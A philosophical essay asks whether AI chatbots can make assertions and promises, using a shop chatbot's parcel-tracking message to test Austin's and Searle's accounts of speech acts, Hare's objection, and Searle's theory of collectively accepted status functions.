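# Whether AI systems can make assertions and promises

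## What is it to assert or promise, and what is a chatbot?

Assertions and promises, like questions, warnings and orders, are speech acts, which are things a speaker does in saying something. To assert is to claim that something is the case, and to promise is to commit oneself to doing something. Philosophers have studied speech acts systematically since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with human speakers in mind. Chatbots are conversational systems that developers build on a language model and train further to give useful answers. They now produce sentences that would count as assertions and promises if a person wrote them. Some philosophers deny that chatbots perform any speech acts. Others, as *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes, accept that chatbots make assertions but not that they perform other speech acts.

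A customer asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is, and it writes, "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning. I'll message you when it reaches the depot." The first sentence looks like an assertion and the second like a promise. If a clerk had typed the same words and the parcel were still on a shelf, the customer could ask him why he said otherwise, and he would have to defend the claim or withdraw it. If he never sent the message, he would have let her down in a way he could not have if he had said nothing. In this normative sense, assertions and promises change what a speaker is answerable for or owes. The clerk takes on a commitment, and the customer gains an entitlement, such as the right to rely on the claim or to demand the message.

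Commitments of this kind are unusual in that they can be undone, which helps to identify them. A speaker who makes a claim on Monday can withdraw it on Wednesday and stop being answerable for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains, following the philosopher Marina Sbisà. Someone who throws a punch, by contrast, can only apologise for it. A promise differs from a claim in that the other person may release the speaker from it.

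### Three kinds of act

The standard vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). A locutionary act is saying something, which means producing words of a language in a grammatical construction, with a more or less definite sense and reference. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying it, such as warning or promising. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!", meaning shoot by "shoot" and referring to a certain woman by "her". This is his locutionary act. His illocutionary act is urging or ordering his hearer to shoot. If he persuades the hearer to do so, that is his perlocutionary act.

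The clerk's locutionary act is writing that the customer's parcel left the warehouse that morning. The illocutionary act is informing the customer of this. The perlocutionary act might be reassuring her, or getting her to stay at home the next day.

Austin's test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether the speaker can make the act explicit by naming it. "I warn you that" works, while "I convince you that" does not. He also counted the speaker's commitment as part of the illocutionary act of promising, not as one of its effects on the hearer. This matters for chatbots because their perlocutionary effects are uncontroversial. The customer may well stop worrying and plan her day around the message, whatever produced it. Anyone who infers a promise from her reliance needs a further premise, for instance that something is a promise if a community treats it as one.

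On Austin's account, the hearer has some part in the illocutionary act, since a speaker has not warned someone who did not hear the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a reason to doubt that the same is true of assertion. In its example, Bill believes that Lisa is still in the room and says that the station is closed after she has left. He has failed to tell her that it is closed, but he seems to have asserted it.

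According to Reiland's *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts*, philosophers widely accept Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts, but many reject his distinction between locutionary and illocutionary acts because of objections by John Searle. Searle did keep a closely related distinction, however, and the argument about chatbots mostly depends on that one.

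### Force and content

"Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first to ask whether this is so, the second to command that it be made so, and the third to assert it. The sentences differ in illocutionary force, which makes an utterance one kind of speech act rather than another. Force can vary even when the words stay the same. "You'll be more punctual in the future" might be a prediction, a command or a threat.

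The chatbot's second sentence, "I'll message you when it reaches the depot," could be a prediction about what the system will do, an announcement of a vague intention, or a promise. A prediction would give the customer a reason to expect a message, but no right to one.

Even if the shop's chatbot wrote "I promise to message you", that would not settle whether it had made a promise, because the dispute is about what has to be in place besides the words. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1964, roughly, that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already guarantees that it is a promise, so there is no need for a separate notion of force. The encyclopedia's counterexample is someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep. The sleep-talker has promised nothing, although the sentence means what it always does.

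Assertions and promises also differ in whether the words are supposed to match the facts or the facts are supposed to match the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the man's purchases are supposed to match his list, while the detective's list is supposed to match the purchases. "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" is like the detective's list, because the sentence is at fault if the parcel is still there. "I'll message you" is more like the husband's, because if no message comes, the fault lies in what happened afterwards. A system might therefore be able to assert but not to promise. Accurate tracking data would help a lot with the first sentence but not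 at all with the second, which needs something that can act later.

### A clock, a parrot and an actor

The customer gets information from the clock on the shop's wall too, and she relies on it. If the clock is slow and shows ten past three, she may blame whoever should have wound it, but nobody has claimed that the time is ten past three. "How do you know?" is a reasonable reply to an assertion, but it makes no sense to ask a clock. One can ask a chatbot and get an answer. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, emphasize this difference. We expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. They argue that advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree, far more than clocks, thermometers and recorded messages do.

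Williams and Bayne offer this only as a prima facie case, which seems right. A chatbot that writes "Sorry, I was mistaken about the parcel" has produced the words of a retraction, but it has retracted something only if it had made a claim in the first place. Such outward behaviour shows that chatbots are much better candidates than clocks, but it can't by itself show that the commitment is there.

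Suppose that the shop keeps a parrot that has picked up "I'll message you". Austin says that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not even uttered a word, because the noise has to belong to a vocabulary and the utterer has to produce it *as* belonging to one. The parrot fails in the same way, so the question of whether it has promised anything doesn't arise. A chatbot, unlike a parrot, can build a new sentence to suit a new order and a new complaint. When Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 (stochastic meaning that chance plays a part in the output), they were in effect denying that this difference is very significant. A chatbot's words certainly conform to English, but it is disputed whether the chatbot meets Austin's further condition by using them *as* English.

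The actor who speaks the line on stage understands it and could make the same promise to a friend after the show. On stage, though, the promise is, as Austin puts it, "hollow or void", because the circumstances are wrong, and no amount of intelligence or understanding would change that. Someone who thinks that chatbots merely play at conversation will see them as similar to the actor, but the customer has not come to see a play, and the shop presents the message to her as news of her order.

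Even so, a promise does not need a sincere intention behind it. A clerk who never means to send the message has still promised to send it. Austin was scathing about the opposite view, which he illustrates with Hippolytus, in the play by Euripides, whose tongue swore an oath but whose heart did not. He says this view gives an excuse to every bigamist and every gambler who won't pay up, and replies that "our word is our bond". He calls an insincere promise an abuse, meaning that the speaker performs the act but does so defectively. In a misfire, by contrast, the act is not performed at all, as when a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct.

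This lets us state the disagreement over the parcel fairly precisely. Suppose the chatbot has no intention of messaging anyone. It has then made a bad promise if it is like the insincere clerk, and no promise if it is like the purser. Austin's rules don't decide between these, because they require only that the "particular persons" be appropriate for the procedure, and he had no occasion to ask whether a machine could be. Williams and Bayne discuss a plausible suggestion for belief and assertion, that a speaker may lack the belief on a given occasion but must be capable of having it.

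### Five questions

People who ask whether a chatbot can "really" tell us things or give its word often have several questions in mind at once:

1. Does the sentence have a meaning?
2. Does the system mean anything by it?
3. Does the system perform a speech act in producing it?
4. Does that act bind the system, by making it answerable or obliging it to do something?
5. Does the output bind anyone else, such as the shop?

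A sentence can be meaningful without anyone asserting it. If someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining", and it happens to be raining, the sentence is meaningful and true, but the speaker has not asserted anything. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot's output is even meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. The shop might still have to answer for what the customer reasonably took the chatbot's message to mean.

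A man who looks at his watch to show his guests that they should go means something by it, while a man who is only checking the time does not. This is called speaker meaning. On the encyclopedia's definition, performing a speech act requires speaker meaning, so a system that means nothing by its words performs none. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens proposes dropping this requirement. He starts from emails that may or may not come from a person. If only human authors can promise, order or offer, then readers who cannot tell who wrote an email can no longer be confident that it contains a promise. He would base an utterance's force on what it adds to the "conversational score", roughly the running record of what has happened in a conversation, rather than on the speaker's intention. Readers could then still take such emails to contain promises. It is less clear that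 the machine itself would owe anything, since the obligation could just as well fall on whoever sent the email.

Airport announcements raise a similar problem. If an employee's announcement is an assertion, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) imagines an enthusiast who is willing to call the computer's version "quasi-assertion", because the speaker's attitudes may make no difference to how passengers gain knowledge from it. The paper then looks for a reason to think the two differ. But even if the enthusiast is right about knowledge, that leaves open who is answerable when an announcement sends a passenger to the wrong gate.

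On some theories, only something that can be answerable can perform the speech act at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that nothing can assert unless the agents it deals with can sanction it, a condition that belongs to the wider debate about norms of assertion. On a view like theirs, to say that the chatbot asserted something is already to say that it can be answerable. None of these views settles the question about the shop. Companies routinely assert things through spokespeople, which philosophers call proxy assertion, and the shop might owe the customer a message even if its chatbot has promised nothing.

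### How a chatbot's words come about

Several of these arguments depend on how a chatbot produces its text. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

The developer starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's numbers to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. A model at this stage continues documents. Given "Where is my parcel?", it might produce a helpful reply, but it might just as well produce a second customer's complaint or the next line of a short story. Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model cannot assert, because its outputs do not have the function of describing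 anything.

Further training changes this, at least to some extent. Developers show the model examples of good conversations, and then have it produce answers that people rate. Some ratings are automated, and may come from another model that grades answers against written guidelines, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. An algorithm adjusts the numbers again so that highly rated answers become more probable. Butlin and Viebahn accept that training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what the available sources support), may give outputs a descriptive function, though they deny that this is enough for assertion. How far training gives outputs that function presumably depends on what the ratings reward, and people who rate an answer without checking it reward what looks true to them.

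Usually this training is over before the customer writes in, and her complaint will not alter the model, although the developer may use records of such conversations to train a later one. The shop, as the operator, adds its own instructions to answer questions about orders, be polite, and never offer a refund. The model receives these with the customer's message, and in many systems in 2026 it writes out some intermediate reasoning, which she may never see, before replying.

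The shop may also connect the model to tools. The model writes a request in a set format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. A system that can act through tools, often over many steps, is an AI agent. With access to the tracking records, the chatbot can base "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" on an entry for that parcel. Without access, it may produce the same sentence because shops often write such things to customers. Tools matter for the second sentence too. If the chatbot has set up an alert, a message will probably go out when the parcel is scanned at the depot. If it has no tool for setting one up, no message will be sent, and the customer cannot tell which is the case.

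Memory complicates the promise further. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it stores a note and adds it to the model's input later. When the parcel arrives, the message may come from a new run of the same model or from a simple script with no model. If the shop has changed suppliers, the message may come from another company's model, using a note from the first.

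## What rules make an utterance a promise, according to Searle?

When a clerk types "I promise to message you" to a customer, he then owes her a message. The physical events, a few keystrokes and some changes on her screen, don't explain why. The philosopher John Searle thought that the keystrokes create an obligation because they fall under rules of a special kind. He described these rules, and the conditions behind them, in enough detail that we can apply them to a chatbot one at a time.

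### Rules that create an activity

Searle (2018) distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something that exists independently of it. For example, people in the United States drive on the right, but they could still drive without that rule, if less safely. The rules of chess are constitutive, because people who did not follow at least a large part of them would not be playing chess at all. A regulative rule typically takes the form of an order, such as "Drive on the right!", while a constitutive rule takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight.

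Constitutive rules make institutional facts possible. Searle contrasts these with brute facts, such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It was an institutional fact that Searle was a professor at Berkeley, since this required universities, professorships and people who accepted them. Institutional facts depend on human acceptance, but they are not just matters of opinion. If Searle is holding a twenty-dollar bill, someone who denies that it is one is mistaken.

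Searle thinks constitutive rules are powerful because people can build one on top of another. Uttering a certain sentence counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married. The results include rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers. These powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. For example, Searle had promised to write the paper in which he explains this, so he had a reason to write it whatever else he was inclined to do.

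Searle also holds that constitutive rules require language. He could train his dog, Tarski, to come when called, but not to play chess or vote, because these activities exist only insofar as someone represents them, and he thinks a dog's symbolism is too simple for that. A chatbot, unlike Tarski, can at least produce a fluent explanation of what a vote is. This would not have impressed Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. If he is right, the chatbot can produce the sentences but lacks understanding. That matters even for the simplest institutional facts, such as the making of a statement. Searle says that one need only be a competent speaker of English to make the statement that snow is white, whereas declaring war takes more than the meanings of words. Whether a chatbot can make statements would then depend on what competence involves.

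### Nine conditions for a promise

Searle begins with promising because, as he explains in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), the third chapter of his book *Speech Acts*, it is a fairly formal act with clear features. He looks for conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a promise that is successful and has no defects. He warns that some defects leave the act standing, so a speaker who fails one of the conditions may still have promised. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, lists all nine. In plainer words, they are:

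1. Normal conditions for speaking and understanding hold.
2. The speaker expresses a proposition in uttering the sentence.
3. In expressing it, the speaker says that he himself will do something in the future.
4. The hearer would prefer him to do it, and he believes that she would.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that he will do it in the normal course of events.
6. He intends to do it.
7. He intends his utterance to place him under an obligation to do it.
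8. He intends to make the hearer believe that conditions 6 and 7 hold, by getting her to recognise that he intends this. He expects her to recognise it because people conventionally use the sentence to produce such beliefs.
9. The rules of their language are such that someone utters the sentence correctly and sincerely if and only if conditions 1 to 8 hold.

The hearer's preference helps distinguish a promise from a threat, such as a debt collector's "I'll call you every day until you pay". The condition about recognition comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, objects that this leaves out convention. He imagines being an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. He wants them to believe that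 he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line of poetry, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" He recites it, hoping they will think he is telling them that he is a German officer. Even so, he does not mean "I am a German officer" by it, because the line means "Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"

Searle concludes that a speaker needs both an intention and words that are conventionally used to express it. The soldier has the intention but doesn't use the right words. The shop's chatbot does use the right words, but according to sceptics about chatbots, it has no such intention.

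From the conditions, Searle extracts rules for using expressions such as "I promise". There are four kinds:

- **Propositional content:** the speaker uses the expression only in talking about some future act of his own.
- **Preparatory:** he uses it only if the hearer would prefer him to do the act and he believes this, and only if it isn't obvious to both of them that he will do it anyway.
- **Sincerity:** he uses it only if he intends to do the act.
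- **Essential:** uttering the expression counts as undertaking an obligation to do the act.

Only the essential rule has the "counts as" form. The others look more like regulative rules within a constitutive system. Searle gives the First Amendment as an example of such a rule, since it limits the power of a government that the rest of the US Constitution creates.

Ogleznev reports that, for Searle, the essential rule applies only if the speaker has satisfied the propositional content and preparatory rules. Searle does not include the sincerity rule, so on his view a speaker can break it and still take on an obligation. The essential rule doesn't mention intention, although the condition it derives from does. Much of the disagreement about machine promises is over whether to treat the rule or the condition as basic. Someone who starts from the rule could say that a chatbot promises whenever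 its words count as an undertaking, while someone who starts from the condition will first ask whether the chatbot intended to undertake anything.

*Speech Acts* also gives rules for assertion. The content can be any proposition. The speaker should have evidence for it, and it should not be obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows it. The sincerity rule requires the speaker to believe the proposition. The essential rule is that the utterance counts as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs. This fits Searle's later classification of speech acts. Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts* summarises it as including acts that commit the speaker to something being the case and acts that commit the speaker to doing something in the future.

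A speaker can assert something without trying to persuade anyone. In 1965 Searle wrote that when he makes an assertion he characteristically tries to convince his hearer of its truth. But when he later classified speech acts, he held that some illocutionary acts, such as statements and promises, have no intended effect on the hearer built into their definition. So the shop's chatbot would not have to be trying to convince the customer that her parcel had left in order to assert it.

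### The conditions applied to the parcel messages

The table applies the nine conditions to the chatbot's two sentences. For the sentence about the warehouse, it uses the corresponding requirements for assertion.

| Condition | "I'll message you when it reaches the depot" | "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal speaking and understanding | Disputed: the exchange is in good English, but it is unclear whether the chatbot knows what it is doing | Disputed, for the same reason |
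| 2. Expressing a proposition | Disputed: some philosophers deny that chatbot outputs have meaning | Disputed, for the same reason |
| 3. Suitable content | Met: the sentence is about a future act of whoever "I" refers to | Met: any proposition will do |
| 4. Hearer's preference, or speaker's evidence | Partly met: the customer wants the message, but it is disputed whether the chatbot believes that she does | Met if the chatbot has the tracking entry, and not met if it is guessing |
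| 5. Not already obvious | Met: the customer can't be sure that a message will come | Met: she asked because she didn't know |
| 6. Sincerity | Disputed: does it intend to send a message? | Disputed: does it believe that the parcel has left? |
| 7. Essential condition | Disputed: does it intend to take on an obligation? | Disputed: does it intend to vouch for the claim? |
| 8. Intending the hearer to recognise an intention | Disputed | Disputed |
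| 9. Rules of the language | Not met as worded, but met by "I promise to message you" | Met: English speakers normally use such sentences to state things |

The two entries marked "not met" are less serious than they look. The rules of English do not reserve "I'll message you" for promises, since it can be a mere prediction, but the clerk can certainly make a promise in those words. Searle's conditions describe an idealised case in which the speaker makes the promise explicit. The other entry concerns evidence, and a clerk who doesn't look up the parcel before telling the customer it has left still makes an assertion, though a careless one.

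The disputed conditions, which could prevent a chatbot's message from being a promise or an assertion, mostly concern intention. Conditions 6, 7 and 8 mention it explicitly, at least in their versions for promising. Condition 2 does not, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that outputs have meaning because they think the necessary intentions are missing. The sincerity condition for assertion involves belief, as does the requirement that a promiser believe the hearer wants the act. The conditions that concern only the sentence or the customer cause much less trouble. For instance, one condition requires that it not be obvious to both parties that a message will come. If it isn't obvious to the customer, that condition is met, whatever is obvious to the chatbot.

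Condition 1 looks like a formality when both parties are human. Searle's earlier paper *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) gives examples of what a promise requires. The speaker and hearer are conscious and speak English, and the speaker is serious, knows what he is doing, and isn't drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play. Searle evidently wanted to exclude cases like sleep-talking. People who are awake normally also have experiences and understand what they are saying, so he did not need to specify which of these matters. A chatbot is never asleep, but this does not show that it is conscious or knows what it is doing.

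### Promising without meaning to perform

The sincerity condition, which requires a speaker to intend to do what they promise, does not settle whether the chatbot has promised. A swindler who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so has still made a promise, so the chatbot may have made one even if it does not intend to send a message.

Like Austin, Searle holds that "insincere promises are promises nonetheless". He says we call the speaker insincere because he purports to have an intention that he lacks. To cover such cases, Searle removes the word "sincerely" from condition 9 and replaces the sincerity condition with a weaker one, which requires only that the speaker intend his utterance to make him *responsible* for intending to do the act. This helps to explain why "I promise to message you, but I don't intend to" sounds strange. The speaker makes himself responsible for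 having an intention and then says that he doesn't have it.

Ogleznev argues that Searle's amendment fails and that an insincere promise is not a promise at all. He objects that the new condition does not distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones, and that Searle leaves unclear how being "responsible for" an intention relates to being under an obligation. The second objection is fair. The first is less convincing, because Searle introduced the new condition to cover what sincere and insincere promises have in common, and he can still use the original condition to tell them apart. One of Ogleznev's own examples also seems to count against him. A husband promises his wife that he will spend the evening at home, and promises his friends that he will spend it with them. He can't sincerely intend to do both, at least if he remembers both promises. Yet whichever party he disappoints can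 complain that he promised, and saying that he never meant it would be a poor defence.

Ogleznev draws a different kind of objection from the linguist Inge Egner, who studied promising in some West African cultures, including the Koma culture in rural Ghana. Egner describes "polite non-binding promises". Someone says "I will come to the ceremony" when both parties know that he won't, because openly declining would suggest that he does not care about the relationship. He does not consider himself obliged to come. Ogleznev concludes that Searle's conditions do not hold for every language. Searle could reply that these speakers are using a sentence that might make a promise elsewhere to perform a different act. Either way, the same words can create an obligation in one community and not in another. If customers came to treat "I'll message you" from a chatbot as mere courtesy, like "Have a nice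 day", it would be hard to argue that the words made a promise, however sophisticated the chatbot was.

If Searle is right about insincerity, a speaker can be obligated to do something he never intended to do. But on Searle's account, he must still intend his utterance to place him under an obligation. A swindler who promises to repay a loan presumably has this intention, because he wants the lender to have his word and act on it.

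Even this weaker requirement has an awkward consequence. Suppose the clerk writes "I promise to message you" while privately intending that his words not oblige him to do anything. Read strictly, Searle's essential condition implies that he has not promised, which gives him much the same excuse that Austin refused to allow Hippolytus. One way to avoid this is to require only that the clerk knowingly present himself as taking on an obligation. His private reservation would then be irrelevant, but he would still have to know what he is doing. Anyone who thinks a chatbot can promise would have to show that it can knowingly present itself in this way, or else argue that what it openly says is enough.

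A speaker can intend to make a promise without intending to promise anything in particular. In *Against the Locutionary Thesis*, Radulescu and Michaelson (2024) describe a commander, Chapaev, who encourages his soldiers before a dangerous battle by promising them his "hand-deed", a word that means nothing as far as he knows, with nothing particular in mind. The soldiers decide that it must be an old term for three acres of land. Three of them survive and ask for their land, and Chapaev, who considers himself bound, provides it. Radulescu and Michaelson argue that he did promise them three acres, although he never intended to promise that in particular.

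One could object that Chapaev only pretended to promise, and that he owes the soldiers land because he deliberately led them to think he had promised it. Radulescu and Michaelson reply that the soldiers can properly say afterwards, "Chapaev promised us three acres of land." If they are right, a speaker does not need to know exactly what he is promising, so a chatbot's patchy grasp of what a depot is might not prevent it from promising. But Chapaev did intend to promise *something*, and his case gives no reason to think a speaker could promise without that intention.

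### From what Jones said to what he ought to do

Why a speaker ought to keep a promise may be a separate question from what makes an utterance a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) distinguishes the view that promises could not exist without a convention from the view that a convention explains why they are binding. Hobbes accepted only the second view. He thought a promise arises from an act of will but is binding only where there is a power to enforce it. David Hume thought promises could not exist without a convention. He also found it mysterious that an act of will could create a new obligation, and compared this to transubstantiation, in which a form of words is supposed to change the nature of bread and wine.

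Searle thinks that once we understand what a promise is, there is no such mystery. His 1964 paper is a challenge to another idea that philosophers trace to Hume, that no set of purely factual statements can entail a statement about what someone ought to do. He gives a series of five:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones made Smith a promise to pay him this money.
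3. By doing this, Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith the money.

To get from 1 to 2, Searle adds two premises. The first is that under certain conditions, anyone who says these words promises to pay Smith five dollars, which he regards as a fact about English. The second is that those conditions hold. The conditions, described earlier, include that Jones is conscious, is serious and knows what he is doing, and Searle calls them "straightforwardly empirical". The step from 2 to 3 holds because to promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation. Other things being equal, someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one, and, again other things being equal, he ought to do what it requires, which gives us 5.

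Searle includes the qualification "other things being equal" because something might make the obligation void, or give Jones a strong reason not to keep his promise. He accepts that people often have to make a value judgement to decide whether anything does, but denies that they always must, because sometimes nobody can offer any reason against paying. If critics still object, he is willing to put the qualification into the conclusion, so that it becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars." He thinks this would still derive an "ought" from an "is".

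The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued that Searle's derivation relies on an unstated moral principle. In "The Promising Game", published in Polish translation as *Gra w obiecywanie* (1984), Hare combines Searle's premise about English with his definition of promising to get the rule that anyone who says "I promise" under the right conditions takes on an obligation. He compares this with a rule of baseball. "In baseball, a player who meets certain conditions must leave the field" is true by definition, because baseball is the game with those rules. Without the words "in baseball", the sentence is an instruction to players, and is neither true by definition nor a report about how people use words. Hare thinks the same is true of the rule of promising.

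Hare imagines a society that has obligations, such as the duty of parents to feed their children, but no way of taking one on just by saying so. Someone suggests that people start using the words "I hereby undertake an obligation", but the others don't see how saying this could oblige anyone to do anything. To make his suggestion work, he has to persuade them to accept a new principle, that people must do what they say they will do when they use these words. If they accept it, they will have to do things they did not have to do before, as well as talk in a new way. Hare concludes that the rule is a moral principle, which Searle has mistaken for a fact about language. Someone who observes that English speakers follow the rule can conclude only that English speakers think Jones ought to pay.

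Searle replies to much of this in his original paper. He distinguishes questions about an institution from questions within it. We can sensibly ask whether we ought to have the institution of promising, which is a question about it. But he thinks that asking, within the institution, whether one ought to keep one's promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also considers an anthropologist who reports that Jones "did what they call promising", and that *according to them* he ought to pay. Searle agrees that this detached description makes no value judgement. But he uses the word "promise" literally in his own argument, and he thinks that anyone who says literally that Jones promised has already granted that, other things being equal, Jones ought to pay.

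I think each of them is right about something. Searle is right that we can't call something a promise, in the full sense, and then add that it creates no obligation. But this does not make anyone accept the institution of promising. *The Varieties of Normativity* likens Searle's derivation to telling citizens that they have a legal duty to obey the law because the law is what imposes legal duties. This is correct, but it explains almost nothing about why they should obey.

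Suppose Jones is the shop's chatbot, and it has written "I hereby promise to message you." Those who think its outputs are meaningless will reject the derivation's starting point. Searle notes that he could have begun with the bare sounds Jones made, but would then have needed further premises to connect them with meanings. For a chatbot, those premises are in dispute.

If we grant that the sentence has its usual meaning, the step from 1 to 2 is the most vulnerable. Searle could call his conditions straightforwardly empirical because we can usually tell whether a person is awake, serious and sober. We have no comparable way to tell whether a chatbot knows what it is doing, and people who agree about all of its behaviour may still disagree about this. After step 2, there is little room to object. Someone might argue that the obligation is void, perhaps because the chatbot can't send messages.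 But on Searle's definitions, one can't consistently say that the chatbot made a real promise and took on no obligation, so anyone who thinks that a machine can't owe anything should deny that it promised.

Hare's objection is stronger for chatbots than for the human Jones. Searle's premise about English is that *anyone* who says the words under the right conditions makes a promise. When he wrote this in 1964, "anyone" meant any person, and English speakers had long accepted the rule for people. They have no equally settled practice for chatbots, so Searle's premise can't be extended to chatbots as a fact about usage. Hare points out that saying "I take possession of this land" could give a settler a right to it in pioneer America, but would hardly do so in the Siberia of his own day, where people did not accept the principle behind it. Extending the rule of promising to machines would likewise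 mean accepting a new principle about who can owe what to whom.

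## Can a community decide that a machine's words count?

English speakers could start to treat a chatbot's "I promise" as a promise. In his later books *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle tried to explain how communities create money, governments and marriages in a world that, according to physics, consists of particles in fields of force. He concluded that these things exist because people accept that they do. If acceptance can turn paper into money, perhaps it could also turn a chatbot's output into an assertion or a promise.

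### How acceptance creates a status

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, explains the central idea with a story about a wall. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and over the years the wall decays until only a line of stones is left. Anyone could step over the stones, but people still accept that they are not supposed to. The stones now do what the wall did, but no longer because of their physical structure. They have a status function, one that a thing or person can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. A knife has an ordinary function, since it can cut regardless of what people think of it.

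Searle says that the acceptance must be collective, in the way that a violinist plays her part as part of *our* playing the symphony. Smit and Buekens (2023) note that he thinks the recognition behind an institution cannot be reduced to recognition by separate individuals. In his view, wolves that hunt in a pack also have collective attitudes, but they lack deontic powers, such as a landowner's authority over her land and her duty to pay tax on it.

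Searle condenses this into a formula, "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A is an action. He treats obligations as negative powers. For instance, people accept that the US president may command the armed forces and must deliver a State of the Union address.

In the 2010 book, Searle adds that people create and maintain every status by representing it as already existing. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he compares this to adjourning a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned." People can create a status without an explicit declaration or an existing rule. If colleagues keep saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, they are treating her as the boss, and she may become the boss as a result. Similarly, if customers and staff kept saying "The chatbot has promised her a message," they might give its messages a new status without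 anyone passing a law.

Even a small group can decide that a machine's words count. Searle once told an audience that being a nerd was not a status function. A student replied that at his high school it was, because the class nerd was expected to help the others with their homework. But a status that only a small group recognises may be of limited use outside it. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto, who observed that many people in poorer countries own land that their neighbours recognise as theirs, but have no title deeds. They can live on the land but can't borrow against it. Similarly, a chatbot's promises might count among a shop's regular customers but not at a bank.

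### Money and companies without bodies

Searle at first assumed that every status rests on some physical thing, as a banknote's status as money rests on a piece of paper. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), an exchange between the two, the philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that most money does not rest on a physical thing, and Searle conceded the point. A blip on a bank's computer disk is a record of the money in an account, much as an IOU is a record of a debt, and nobody can buy anything with the blip.

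Companies are an even clearer case. When someone completes the legal formalities in California, a company comes into existence, although it is not identical with any building, person or group of people. Searle says the law creates such a company "out of nothing". The company can sign contracts and take on debts for which its shareholders are not personally liable.

One argument that chatbots could make promises starts from Searle's view that an utterance is a promise because it counts as one, and that what it counts as depends on collective acceptance. A community that accepts companies as parties to contracts has already decided that a promiser needs no body or brain of its own, so it could also accept chatbots as promisers. A chatbot's "I'll message you" would then be a promise in the same way that a banknote is money. Objecting that the chatbot doesn't *really* promise would be the same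 mistake as objecting that banknotes are really just paper.

One difficulty is that people can count something as money and be wrong. Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills, which people there accept as dollars. Searle replies that the bills are fake because people also accept criteria for what makes a bill genuine, and these criteria override what anyone thinks of a particular bill. If customers treat the chatbot's message as a promise because they think it intends to keep its word, and it has no intentions, they are in the same position as the Albanians, who would stop accepting the bills if they knew the bills were forged. To give the message the status of a promise, a community would have to accept it as one while knowing what chatbots are.

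Another difficulty is that some rights and duties don't seem to depend on acceptance. Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, objects that on Searle's account human rights exist only because people collectively accept them. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* makes the same objection, arguing that people have these rights even where nobody recognises them. If the duty to keep a promise is also independent of acceptance, a community can't impose it on a chatbot just by agreeing to. And if chatbots had whatever it takes to owe someone something, they would owe it even if the community denied it.

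### What a status requires of its bearer

A banknote can be money without doing or understanding anything, but other statuses require more. Searle contrasts money with a driving licence, which permits people to do something they are already able to do. California can choose whether to include a multiple-choice test, but the requirement that licensed drivers be able to drive is not arbitrary, and a licence would not give that ability to someone who lacked it.

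Offices are different again. Appointing someone head of a university department gives her new powers, but she has to exercise them, and to do that she has to know that she is the head. A country can make a four-year-old king, but someone else will have to govern until he grows up.

We need to separate the speaker from the words before asking which of these a speaker resembles. The words of a promise are rather like an IOU. They don't have to do anything, and people can agree to give almost any marks this status. So a community could decide that "I'll message you" on a shop's website counts as a promise. But with an IOU, the borrower still has to repay the loan. Similarly, if the words on the website count, someone owes the customer a message, and it may well be the shop.

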